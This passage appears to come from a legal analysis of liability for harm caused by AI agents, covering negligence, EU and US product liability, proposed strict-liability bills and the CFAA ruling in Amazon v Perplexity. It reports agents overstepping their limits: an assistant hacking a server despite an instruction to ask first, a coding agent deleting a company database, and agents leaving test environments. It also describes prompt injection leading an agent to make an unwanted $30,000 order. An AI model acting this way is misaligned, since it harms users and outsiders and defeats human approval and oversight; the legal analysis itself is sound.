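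Some members of the Singapore group argued that because AI agents are known to be unpredictable, their unpredictability is foreseeable, and developers, deployers and users have all accepted the risk. They added that autonomy is partly a design choice, since somebody decided to give the agent a tool such as a web browser. Taken literally, the first argument would make every consequence foreseeable, so foreseeability would no longer limit liability. IMDA concludes that foreseeability would probably remain a problem unless the claimant could point to a defined type of harm.

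Incidents can supply that definition. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* recounts how, in summer 2026, OpenAI's hacking agents, which the company had not properly contained, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. IMDA had published its paper in May, when members could still describe hacking as an abnormal escalation for a personal assistant. A developer whose assistant now breaks into a server will find that harder to argue, although OpenAI's agents were built for hacking and Alice's assistant was not.

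The foreseeability rule may also benefit developers who don't investigate how their systems could cause harm. Rane (2026), in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, argues that people should not be expected to predict harmful AI behaviour, since it is often unlike human behaviour. Whether harm is foreseeable therefore depends largely on how thoroughly the system's creators have investigated it, and they currently have little incentive to do so. Negligence law partly addresses this problem, because the standard is what a reasonable developer ought to have known. But a claimant who relies on that standard has to work out what the missing tests would have shown.

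### Purely financial loss

Outsiders face another obstacle if they lose money without suffering injury or property damage. Negligence law in England and most American states allows claims for this "pure economic loss" only in limited circumstances.

*Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973) shows how English courts limit recovery for financial loss caused by carelessness. Contractors carelessly cut the power cable to a steel factory. The factory recovered the value of the metal that spoiled in its furnace and the profit it would have made on that metal, but nothing for the other batches it could not process while the power was off. In 2019 the Supreme Court of California also rejected claims by businesses that lost customers when a huge gas leak drove local residents from their homes. Courts limit such claims because they worry that one careless act can cause financial loss to an almost unlimited number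 of people.

A claim can succeed if the defendant assumed responsibility towards the claimant, for instance by giving advice that it knew the claimant would rely on. This is why Air Canada had to compensate the passenger whom its chatbot misled about fares. An outsider who has had no contact with an AI agent except being harmed by it will rarely be able to show that the defendant assumed such a responsibility.

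Bristows' *Can AI be sued* reports that in its January draft the Taskforce described the negligence analysis as essentially the same for physical and economic loss. The elements are the same, but a duty of care is much harder to establish when the loss is purely economic. Singapore applies the *Spandeck* test to every kind of loss, so it has no general rule against recovery for pure economic loss, though a claim can still fail for lack of proximity.

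In the purchasing example, the firm's $30,000 loss is purely economic, so if it had no contract with the sourcing company, it would have to show that the company had assumed responsibility for the safety of its replies. A company that only answered another AI agent's request for offers probably did not assume that responsibility. The courts have not settled whether erasing someone's data counts as damage to property, and this could decide whether the victim of an AI agent's deletion has a claim.

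### What each actor should have done for Alice's victims

The Singapore working group tested these rules on Alice's case. It assumed that Z had taken the usual cybersecurity measures and that Alice had been fairly careful, reminding the assistant with every new task to ask first. In its written reasoning, the assistant identified the hack as a high-impact action that needed her permission, which it could not get while she was asleep.

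Members agreed that carelessness by any of the companies, or by Alice, could foreseeably harm Z and the people whose files leaked. They were much less sure about proximity. Company Y may have been best placed to prevent the hack, but a duty to everyone whose data its assistant might reach would be close to a duty to the whole world. The opposing argument was that companies release these products for large-scale use and people expect them to keep patching security flaws. Some members also thought that a company with more control over an AI agent was closer, in law, to the agent's potential victims.

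Assuming that a duty existed, the group considered what reasonable care might have involved.

| Actor | Reasonable measures | Unresolved question |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to follow instructions, build in safeguards against illegal or harmful acts, and disclose known weaknesses | How far it must anticipate particular uses of a general-purpose model |
| Tool provider | Supply a browser tool that works correctly and securely | Whether it should also block risky actions, such as visits to websites known to be harmful |
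| Company Y | Test whether the assistant obeys users and avoids illegal acts, add safeguards if it does not, and give users a way to supervise it | How specific its warnings must be when the assistant can do almost anything |
| Alice | Tell the assistant to ask before risky steps, and monitor it | How much monitoring to expect of an ordinary user |
| Z | Take standard cybersecurity measures | Whether to guard against AI agents in particular, for example with tests that only humans can pass |

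The tool provider has a good defence because its browser tool did not malfunction and only carried out the clicks that the model chose. Members proposed judging Alice by the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user". Constant monitoring would be a heavy burden on someone who bought an assistant to save time, and it would have required her to stay up past midnight. A better-worded instruction might have made no difference, since the assistant seems to have disregarded the one she gave. That inference relies on the assistant's written reasoning, which may not accurately reflect how the model reached its output.

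Company Y is the most promising defendant on these facts. Alice's instruction was only text for the model to read, whereas Y could have built the approval step into ordinary software that the model could not override. Y's warning that the assistant might take unexpected actions is a weak defence against a claim by outsiders, who never saw it and could not have acted on it.

The group was also divided on remoteness. Some members thought the losses were too remote because hacking was so abnormal for a tool that books restaurants and classes. Others argued that unexpected behaviour was itself foreseeable. They also recognised that the hack could still have happened even if everyone in the chain had taken reasonable care, in which case negligence law would leave the losses with the victims.

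In England or the United States, the claims would also face the problem of pure economic loss, since the victims of the identity theft lost money and Z lost income while its service was down. Some American courts have been more willing to allow claims over stolen data. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania allowed employees to sue their employer in negligence for failing to protect their personal information. But that duty fell on the organisation that collected and stored the data, and the closest equivalent here is Z, which had taken the usual precautions.

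### Whether autonomy increases a developer's liability

According to Pinsent Masons, the Taskforce thought that the more an AI system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for harm the system causes while operating autonomously. The Taskforce considered it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for such harm, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Liability would depend largely on what the AI could do, how autonomous it was and how much supervision it had or should have had.

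A&O Shearman highlights a different passage, in which the Taskforce acknowledged that courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable at higher levels of autonomy unless tort law develops. The passage concerns AI agents that complete parts of a task with very little human input, and groups of agents that behave in unintended ways.

A system's autonomy can both help and hinder a claim against its developer. A developer that sells a system to run unattended has taken over decisions that the user would otherwise make, so it has less scope to blame the user for poor supervision, and a court may expect more testing and stronger safeguards. But as the system's behaviour becomes less predictable, a claimant will find it harder to show that the harm was foreseeable and that a particular failure by the developer caused it. The Taskforce's prediction is therefore most convincing for kinds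 of behaviour that developers already know about, such as deleting files or making unwanted purchases.

The wording of the Taskforce's exception could also help defendants. Under *Hughes*, the type of harm must be foreseeable, but the Taskforce referred to the kind of act. Company Y could have foreseen that a misbehaving assistant might expose private data, but it might still argue that hacking was not a foreseeable kind of act. A court that followed *Hughes* closely should give that argument little weight once it had found a duty of care.

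### The defence that the AI acted on its own

A defendant might dispute causation instead of foreseeability, claiming that the AI's own choice, rather than anything the defendant did, caused the harm. This argument treats the software like an independent person whose wrongdoing breaks the chain of causation.

California's AB 316 has barred this defence since the start of 2026. The statute covers both users and developers, so it would apply to Alice, the model developer and Company Y.

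AB 316 does not make any of them liable, however. The claimant must still establish negligence or some other ground for the claim, and defendants may still bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. Company Y could not defend itself in a Californian court by arguing that the assistant hacked Z on its own initiative. It could still argue that no reasonable company would have expected a booking assistant to hack anyone. These arguments are similar, so courts will have to check that defendants do not present the barred one as an argument about foreseeability.

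Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, criticised the same defence at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. He objected to describing AI agents as if they were people. If someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, he said, nobody asks, "what do we do about the tool?" He also claimed, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, that when AI companies have said a system escaped human control, the audit trails later showed that it had followed its instructions. Ferguson wants to use the FTC's existing powers, and suggested that its authority over companies that fail to disclose data breaches might extend to AI developers.

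His comparison works for an AI agent that carried out its instructions, but it is less helpful when the agent departed from them, as Alice's agent and the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database did. Brinsa points out that the PocketOS agent broke its written rules but used only the access people had given it. That access is a better basis for holding a company responsible, because no one needs to have ordered the harmful act.

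Ferguson has supported limits on developers' liability for what their products do. In 2024, as an ordinary commissioner, he dissented from an FTC case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. He thought that if a product has lawful uses, its provider should be liable only if the provider knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use it to break the law. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025.

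By early October 2026 the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Zweifel-Keegan reports that the inquiry covers controls on AI agents, the handling of consumer data and incidents in which agents operated outside their test environments. Ferguson's remarks suggest how the agency may use its powers, but they have no legal force. An FTC case would also not give Z or the identity theft victims a claim for damages, because private parties cannot sue under the FTC Act.

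## Liability without proof of carelessness

Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness, so it could help the victims in Alice's case even if every company had taken reasonable care. Existing law imposes it mainly on makers of defective products and people who carry out unusually dangerous activities. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would extend it to AI developers. Most of these existing and proposed rules protect people's bodies, property or personal data, so they would do little to help a firm that has lost $30,000 on unwanted packaging.

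### Products and defects

A claimant in product liability must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused harm. The usual American definitions come from the 1998 Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability. It defines a product as tangible property distributed commercially, and includes other things if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property.

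American law recognises three kinds of defect:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a crack in one bottle out of a million.
- A design defect exists if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and its absence makes the product unsafe.
- A warning defect exists if reasonable instructions or warnings would have done the same.

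Liability is fully strict only for manufacturing defects, where the maker is liable even if it took every possible precaution. Claims about design and warnings depend on what was foreseeable and reasonable, so in practice they closely resemble negligence claims.

### Whether exceeding instructions is a defect

Product liability is about safety, so an AI agent is not defective merely because it exceeded its instructions. If an agent orders brown boxes when its user asked for blue ones, it has only done its job badly, and the user's remedy is in contract.

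An AI model's harmful disobedience is hard to classify as a manufacturing defect. Such a defect is a departure from the maker's design, not from the user's wishes, and every customer normally gets the same model. A claimant could argue that the maker designed the model to obey, so each disobedient act departs from the design. A court that accepted this argument would hold developers liable for harmful disobedience however good their safeguards were.

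A design claim is more promising. A plausible alternative design was for Company Y to put the approval step in ordinary software instead of relying on the model to ask Alice first. The same argument applies to a purchasing agent whose supplier offered no way to enforce a spending limit outside the model. The argument is weaker if the supplier offered such a control and the customer left it switched off.

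An agent's departure from its instructions can still be evidence of a defect. American courts may infer a defect from the kind of accident that ordinarily results from one, such as a bottle exploding in someone's hand. Lanphear, a product liability lawyer at the firm Reed Smith, doubts that this reasoning applies easily to AI, because a model's ordinary behaviour depends on its training data, its safeguards, where a company deploys it and what the user typed. The inference seems fair when an assistant hacks a server to book a class, but much less fair when it overpays for eggs.

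### The EU Product Liability Directive

Directive 2024/2853 makes software a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products placed on the EU market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside any commercial activity. Pure information, such as the contents of an e-book, is not a product.

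Only human beings can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage:

| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Discrimination or loss of privacy alone |
| Damage to property | Damage to the defective product itself, or to property used exclusively for professional purposes |
| Destruction or corruption of data | Data used for professional purposes, and leaks that leave the data intact |
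| Financial loss that follows from covered damage | Purely financial loss |

If Alice's assistant had deleted her family photographs, she could claim the cost of recovering them, though she would have lost nothing if she could restore them from a backup at no cost. The identity theft victims could not claim for their stolen money, because the assistant exposed their files without destroying them. PocketOS could not have claimed for its deleted database either, because it is a company and used the data for business.

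A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's foreseeable uses, its ability to keep learning, its cybersecurity and the effect of other products that people can be expected to connect to it. One recital states that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm from that behaviour. This comes close to treating an agent's harmful disobedience as a defect, although recitals guide interpretation and do not bind courts by themselves. The claimant must still have suffered a covered kind of damage.

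#### Who counts as the manufacturer

Suppose Company Y sells an assistant under its own name, built with an AI model from one supplier and a browser tool from another. Y is the manufacturer of the whole assistant, and the model and the tool are components. A component's maker is liable alongside Y if the component was defective and made the assistant defective. The maker has a defence if the fault lay in Y's design or in the instructions Y gave the maker.

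This rule on components applies only if Y built the component in, or authorised or consented to its connection. If Alice plugs in a tool that Y never approved, she may have to show that the tool is itself a defective product. A remote service that the assistant uses can also count as a component if the assistant would lose one of its functions without it.

A business that only uses an AI agent it has bought is not a manufacturer. It can become a manufacturer by substantially modifying the agent outside the original manufacturer's control, or by building an agent for its own use. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can sue the importer or, failing that, certain other businesses in the supply chain. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the claimant can recover the full amount from any of them.

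A third party's wrongdoing does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim if a defect also contributed to the damage. If a defective AI assistant deleted someone's photographs, the manufacturer could not pay the victim less because an attacker had planted the instruction to delete them. The claimant would still have to prove that the assistant's vulnerability to such instructions was a defect, which is uncertain when competing products share the same weakness.

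#### Proof and defences

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive helps with each step that depends on technical evidence. Once the claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes a defect if the defendant does not comply, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage.

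Claims about AI agents will probably rely most on another presumption, which applies when a case is so technically complex that the claimant would find it excessively difficult to prove a defect or a causal link, even after disclosure. The claimant then need only show that the defect or link is likely, and the court will presume it. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may remove this defence. Prompt injection is a well-known weakness, so a developer could not use the defence simply because nobody knows how to eliminate it. Manufacturers also remain responsible for defects that arise later from software updates under their control, or from their failure to supply updates needed for safety.

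Under the directive, no contract term can exclude or limit a manufacturer's liability to the injured person. Y's terms, which make Alice responsible for whatever the assistant does, would therefore not defeat her claim for her photographs.

#### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault caused the AI's output. It could have helped people claim for losses that the product directive excludes, where national law allowed such claims. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

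Incidents involving AI agents have since revived the debate. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for trying again. For now, claimants with financial losses must rely on contract and on the differing negligence rules of 27 countries.

### Software as a product in England and the United States

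England still has the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the old European directive. The Act defines a product as "any goods or electricity", and it is unsettled whether that includes software supplied over the internet. The Act does not cover damage to business property.

American courts traditionally treated software as a service, which usually kept it outside strict product liability. Lanphear reports, however, that recent decisions have let some claims over software and AI proceed. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* gives the example of *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a 2025 case about a chatbot that allegedly contributed to a teenager's death. The court let a product liability claim against the chatbot's developer continue but did not decide that the chatbot was defective.

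Courts are reluctant to treat words and ideas as products, which is part of the difficulty in applying strict product liability to software. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a book about wild mushrooms, and the Ninth Circuit refused to treat the book's contents as a product. It said software that fails to produce its intended result might be different. An AI agent that deletes files fits that remark better than a chatbot that gives bad advice, because the harm comes from the software's actions rather than from something a person read.

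### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 to settle the question nationally. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the bill would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue. Congress has not passed it, and Lanphear thinks it is unlikely to pass in its current form.

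A developer would be liable for careless design, careless failure to warn, breach of an express promise or an unreasonably dangerous defect. Only the last is strict liability. Breaking a relevant safety law would establish a defect, while complying with one would only be evidence that there was none. According to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a claimant could succeed without showing an alternative design if the existing design was "manifestly unreasonable".

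Deployers would be liable if they substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. They could also be held liable in place of a developer that was insolvent or out of the court's reach. National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) notes that a deployer could otherwise ask the court to dismiss the claim.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's bill, the *AI LEAD Act*, goes much further than the EU directive because its definition of harm includes "financial or reputational injury". The headings of its main sections refer to "harm to business or consumer", but the sponsors' summary lists only government lawyers, individuals and classes of individuals as possible claimants, so it is doubtful whether an incorporated firm could sue in its own name.

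Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft of the Trump America AI Act contains a title with almost the same headings. *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, describes the draft as a move towards product liability, combined with a duty on developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm.

### Dangerous activities

The older kind of strict liability comes from *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. The House of Lords held that someone who brings a dangerous thing onto their land for a non-natural use is liable if it escapes and causes damage, even if they were not careless. IMDA notes that Singapore courts have applied the rule to hot works, such as welding.

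Members of IMDA's working group disagreed about whether liability without proof of carelessness could cover AI agents. Some found the escape of a dangerous substance a useful analogy for an agent that behaves unexpectedly. Others were wary of calling agents dangerous.

English courts have narrowed the rule in *Rylands v Fletcher*, on the escape of dangerous things from land, so much that it would be difficult to apply to AI agents by analogy. The claimant must have an interest in land that the escape damaged, and cannot recover for personal injury. The thing must be exceptionally dangerous, and the type of damage must have been foreseeable. The deliberate act of a stranger is also a defence. In *Rickards v Lothian* (1913), the occupier was not liable for a flood after a stranger blocked a basin and left the tap running. A company whose AI agent followed a planted instruction would argue that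 the harm was likewise caused by a stranger.

American law can impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities whether or not they involve land. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a highly significant and foreseeable risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and is not in common use. Blasting is the standard example. AI agents sometimes cause harm despite reasonable care, but most do work that carries little risk of physical harm, such as writing code, answering customers or making bookings, and their use is spreading quickly. The rule could more plausibly cover developing a model powerful enough to help someone build a biological weapon.

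### The CLAIM Act and the SAFE AI Act

In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) says the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers over harm that AI agents cause. The developer would have to pay even if it proved it had taken reasonable care, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). A rival bill from Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable for failing to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities.

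The CLAIM Act would help Z and the identity theft victims because they would no longer have to show what a careful developer would have done. It would matter a great deal whether the final text defines "developer" as the company that trained the model or the one that built the assistant, because the company that built the assistant may have made the decision that let it act without approval.

Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy take a similar approach in their draft Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, which mainly aims to create federal safety requirements for the most advanced models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would also hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan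 AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) mentions civil penalties, which are separate from this liability because they punish a company but do not compensate anyone.

The word "unintended" could be difficult to apply. Company Y's case is simple because nobody there intended its assistant to hack Z. But when a stranger plants an instruction, the stranger intends the resulting act, even though the developer and the user do not. If a developer could rely on the stranger's intention to avoid liability, the clause would not cover one of the most common ways AI agents go wrong.

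### The Future of Life Institute's model bills

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has written two bills for American states to adopt. Both cover "frontier" models, meaning very capable general-purpose models. Under either bill, a developer could not defend itself by arguing that its model acted autonomously.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would treat each frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. The claimant would still have to prove a defect under the state's existing law, but courts would also consider specific safeguards, including approval of each action when a person is directing the model, the ability to stop it in time, and reasonable resistance to prompt injection. An approval button that nobody could realistically use would not necessarily protect the developer from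 liability.

A developer could avoid liability by proving that someone else had substantially altered the model in an unforeseeable way and that the alteration caused the harm. Ordinary customisation would not qualify. Developers would have to keep test results and logs for at least six years, and a court could draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce them.

The bill would also make developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable for a defective model, to the extent that each helped cause the harm. The drafters complain that developers shift liability to businesses that cannot test or fix the model, but their definition of "deployer" covers anyone who uses a frontier model, even for their own purposes, so it includes Alice. If a court found that her instructions helped cause the hack, a victim could recover the whole loss from her, leaving her to seek contributions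 from the companies.

The second bill, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), would treat frontier development as an "ultra-hazardous activity". Only frontier developers would be liable, not deployers, tool providers or end users, and victims would not have to prove a defect. A developer that published its model for others to run would also be strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophes over the next five years.

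According to the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the bill applies only to harm that includes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over twelve months. The bill therefore avoids the objection that ordinary AI agents are not dangerous enough for this kind of liability, but only by excluding almost everything they do.

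### The case against new strict liability

The Trump administration wants AI companies to face lawsuits under existing law. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would work better than new rules. President Trump has also said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. On 9 October 2026, the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned companies to disclose incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm".

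The advantage of this approach is that courts can judge each case on its facts and need not fit a fast-changing technology into a statutory definition. Bessent told Congress that safety depends on making "the creators" liable "for what they build and generate", which is broader than current law. A developer is not generally liable for everything its model does, and a claimant must show carelessness, a defect or some other legal wrong to win. Stanciuc quotes Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, as warning that AI agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

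IMDA raises a different objection, that strict liability could create liability with no clear limit and moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when somebody else will bear the loss. Strict liability could also spare users and outsiders the cost of working out which company was at fault, for instance if one party had to compensate the victim first and then recover the money from the others. The working group cautioned against adopting product liability laws for AI without further study.

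A general-purpose AI agent may have millions of users and access to anything they connect to it, so its developer could not easily estimate its liability or insure against it. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by capping liability or by limiting the kinds of harm covered, as the EU did. Moral hazard is a good reason to reduce a careless user's own claim, but a weak reason to reduce the claims of people like the identity theft victims, who had no dealings with the assistant and could not have taken precautions against it.

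### When several parties control part of the risk

Supporters of strict liability often argue that the party best able to prevent the harm should pay for it. The LawAI think tank makes this argument about malicious misuse. It points out that a victim may otherwise have a claim only against a hostile individual with little money, and proposes putting responsibility on those most able to protect and compensate victims.

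The argument works well when one party clearly has the most control, but often none does, as in the PocketOS deletion. Any of three companies might have prevented that deletion on its own: PocketOS by guarding its token, Railway by delaying deletions, or Anysphere by checking the model's commands. Better training by Anthropic would have made such deletions less likely for every customer.

The cheapest precaution also varies from case to case. In the purchasing example it was probably a hard limit on the payment credential, which the firm, the agent's supplier or the payment provider might have been able to set. The model's developer could only have made the model less likely to act on planted text. If the developer had to pay for every such order, it would probably raise its prices for everyone, including customers who had set limits. Careless customers would also have less reason to set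 limits.

Developers could partly address this by charging more for risky uses or requiring a limit on an agent's payments, much as an insurer requires a business to install sprinklers. A developer also sees failures across many customers, so it can learn from an accident that any one customer would regard as a freak event.

It therefore makes sense to treat claims by outsiders differently from claims by users. There is a good case for letting outsiders recover their losses from any company that contributed to the risk, because outsiders control none of the precautions. The companies would then divide the cost according to how much control each had. The firm in the purchasing example, however, controlled one of the precautions, and always refunding its $30,000 would remove much of its incentive to use it.

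### Why the $30,000 loss falls outside most of these rules

The firm's loss is purely financial, which is as much an obstacle here as in negligence. American courts generally leave such losses to contract law, even when a defective product caused them. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the US Supreme Court applied that rule under maritime law to faulty ship turbines that had damaged only themselves. Most states follow a similar rule.

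| Rule or proposal | Main obstacle for the firm |
|---|---|
| EU directive | The firm is a company, and its loss is purely financial |
| Existing American product liability | The loss is purely financial, and the software may not count as a product |
| *Rylands v Fletcher* and its American counterpart | There was no damage to land and no physical harm |
| AI LEAD Act | The bill covers financial injury, but the firm must prove a ground of liability and may not be able to sue in its own name |
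| CLAIM Act and SAFE AI Act drafts | They protect third parties, and the firm was the purchasing agent's user |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | The bill does not define "harm", so a court may apply the state's usual limits on financial loss |
| AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act | The loss is far below the thresholds |

The firm has one way around the obstacle in the two congressional drafts. Because it was a third party to the sourcing company's AI agent, it could argue that the agent committed a harmful act when it passed on the planted instruction. The firm could then claim against that agent's developer, if the final text covered financial loss.

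The seller might have a better claim than the firm. If a court decided that the order did not bind the firm, the loss would fall on the seller, which was a third party to the purchasing agent. The seller could recover the $30,000 from the purchasing agent's developer under a law that covered financial loss. If the contract stood, the firm could not recover the same amount under that law.

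## Entering another company's computer system

Breaking into a company's servers, as Alice's assistant did to Z, is a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, the main US federal law against hacking. Prosecutors can bring charges under the Act, and some victims can sue.

The Act is easy to apply to a hacker who picks a computer and breaks into it. It is harder to apply when a customer sends an AI agent to a website whose owner has banned such agents, because either the customer or the company that supplies the agent might count as the visitor. It is harder still when an AI agent breaks into a system that nobody asked it to enter.

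### What a claimant must prove

Website owners usually sue under the part of the Act that deals with obtaining information. As Cooley sets out, the owner must show that the defendant:

- intentionally accessed a computer
- did so without authorisation, or went beyond the access it had
- obtained information by doing so
- took it from a "protected computer", which in practice means almost any computer connected to the internet
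- caused at least $5,000 of loss within one year.

"Loss" here covers only the cost of investigating an intrusion and restoring data or systems, and money lost because a service was interrupted. Z could therefore count its engineers' time and the income it lost while its service was down. The firm in the purchasing example could not count the $30,000 it lost on packaging, because no interruption caused that loss.

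The access must be intentional. In 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in this part of the law so that people who strayed into a computer by mistake would not be criminals. Another part of the Act covers reckless damage to computers, but it still requires that the person intended the access that led to the damage.

### Whose permission counts

In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), Power ran a site that brought people's social-network accounts together in one place, and Facebook users had given it access to theirs. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop, but Power continued. The Ninth Circuit held that Power needed permission from Facebook as well as from the users, so its visits after the letter violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), no court had applied that rule to AI agents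 before Amazon sued Perplexity.

The Supreme Court read the Act more narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had searched a licence-plate database for money, against his department's policy. The court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database and the policy only limited his reasons for using it. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down, but did not decide whether a contract can close the gate or only a technical barrier can.

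Under *Van Buren*, technical permission matters more for the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) than it does in agency law. If a system's owner issues a credential that gives access to an area, using it there for a forbidden purpose is probably not hacking. For example, the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database probably had no actual authority to do so, but the token it used gave access to everything in the account.

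### How Perplexity's assistant shopped on Amazon

Perplexity's shopping agent, called the Assistant, is part of Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's computer. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), when a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site, and the browser then communicates with Amazon.

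Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products would not be allowed in the store. Ropes & Gray (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to use a distinctive user-agent string (the label that identifies a browser to a website), which would have let Amazon detect and block the Assistant. Amazon's other technical blocks failed. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of evading identification and putting customers' data at risk. It also complained that Comet made shopping worse, for example by not offering to add a product to an existing delivery.

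Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal district court in northern California, granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the case is decided. She thought the question was close but followed *Power Ventures*, so the customers' permission was not enough once Amazon had refused. The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to enter Amazon's protected systems and required it to destroy data obtained that way, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The order never took effect, because Chesney gave Perplexity a week to go to the Ninth Circuit, which suspended the order while it considered the appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports.

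### The Ninth Circuit's decision

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction because Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers. The judges took access to mean entering a computer system. They found that "Perplexity itself does not directly communicate with Amazon's servers", because everything passes through the browser on the customer's machine.

Amazon also argued that Perplexity itself entered Amazon's servers through the Assistant, because Perplexity's servers sent the Assistant instructions on what to do inside customers' accounts. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and payment details at checkout without making Apple the shopper. The court sided with Perplexity. It said that sending instructions to the Assistant did not by itself amount to entering Amazon's servers, and that the customer had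 entered them with the Assistant's help.

The Assistant could not be the intruder either, because the CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and the court took that word to mean a person or organisation. The court said the Assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

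The judges distinguished *Power Ventures* on its facts. Power's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook, and the court in that case had assumed that Power accessed Facebook, then considered whether it had permission. The judges thought Comet was closer to the browser extension in a later case, *Meta v. BrandTotal*. That extension collected data that Facebook had already sent to the user's computer. The Assistant does much more than the extension did, but in both cases the company's servers never contacted the website's servers.

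The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. On Amazon's reading, a customer who asked the Assistant to buy something might be guilty of helping Perplexity hack Amazon. Amazon's claim under California's anti-hacking statute failed for the same reason as its federal claim. The California statute defines access more broadly, but it still applies to the person who accesses the computer or causes the access.

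Cooley reports that the judges found Amazon's evidence of harm weak and abstract, since much of it concerned the chance that the Assistant would miss the best price or product. They also found Amazon's cybersecurity concerns unconvincing. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted by MediaPost).

Like the electronic-commerce statutes, the ruling places responsibility on the user and leaves the company that supplies the AI agent in the background.

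### What the court left open

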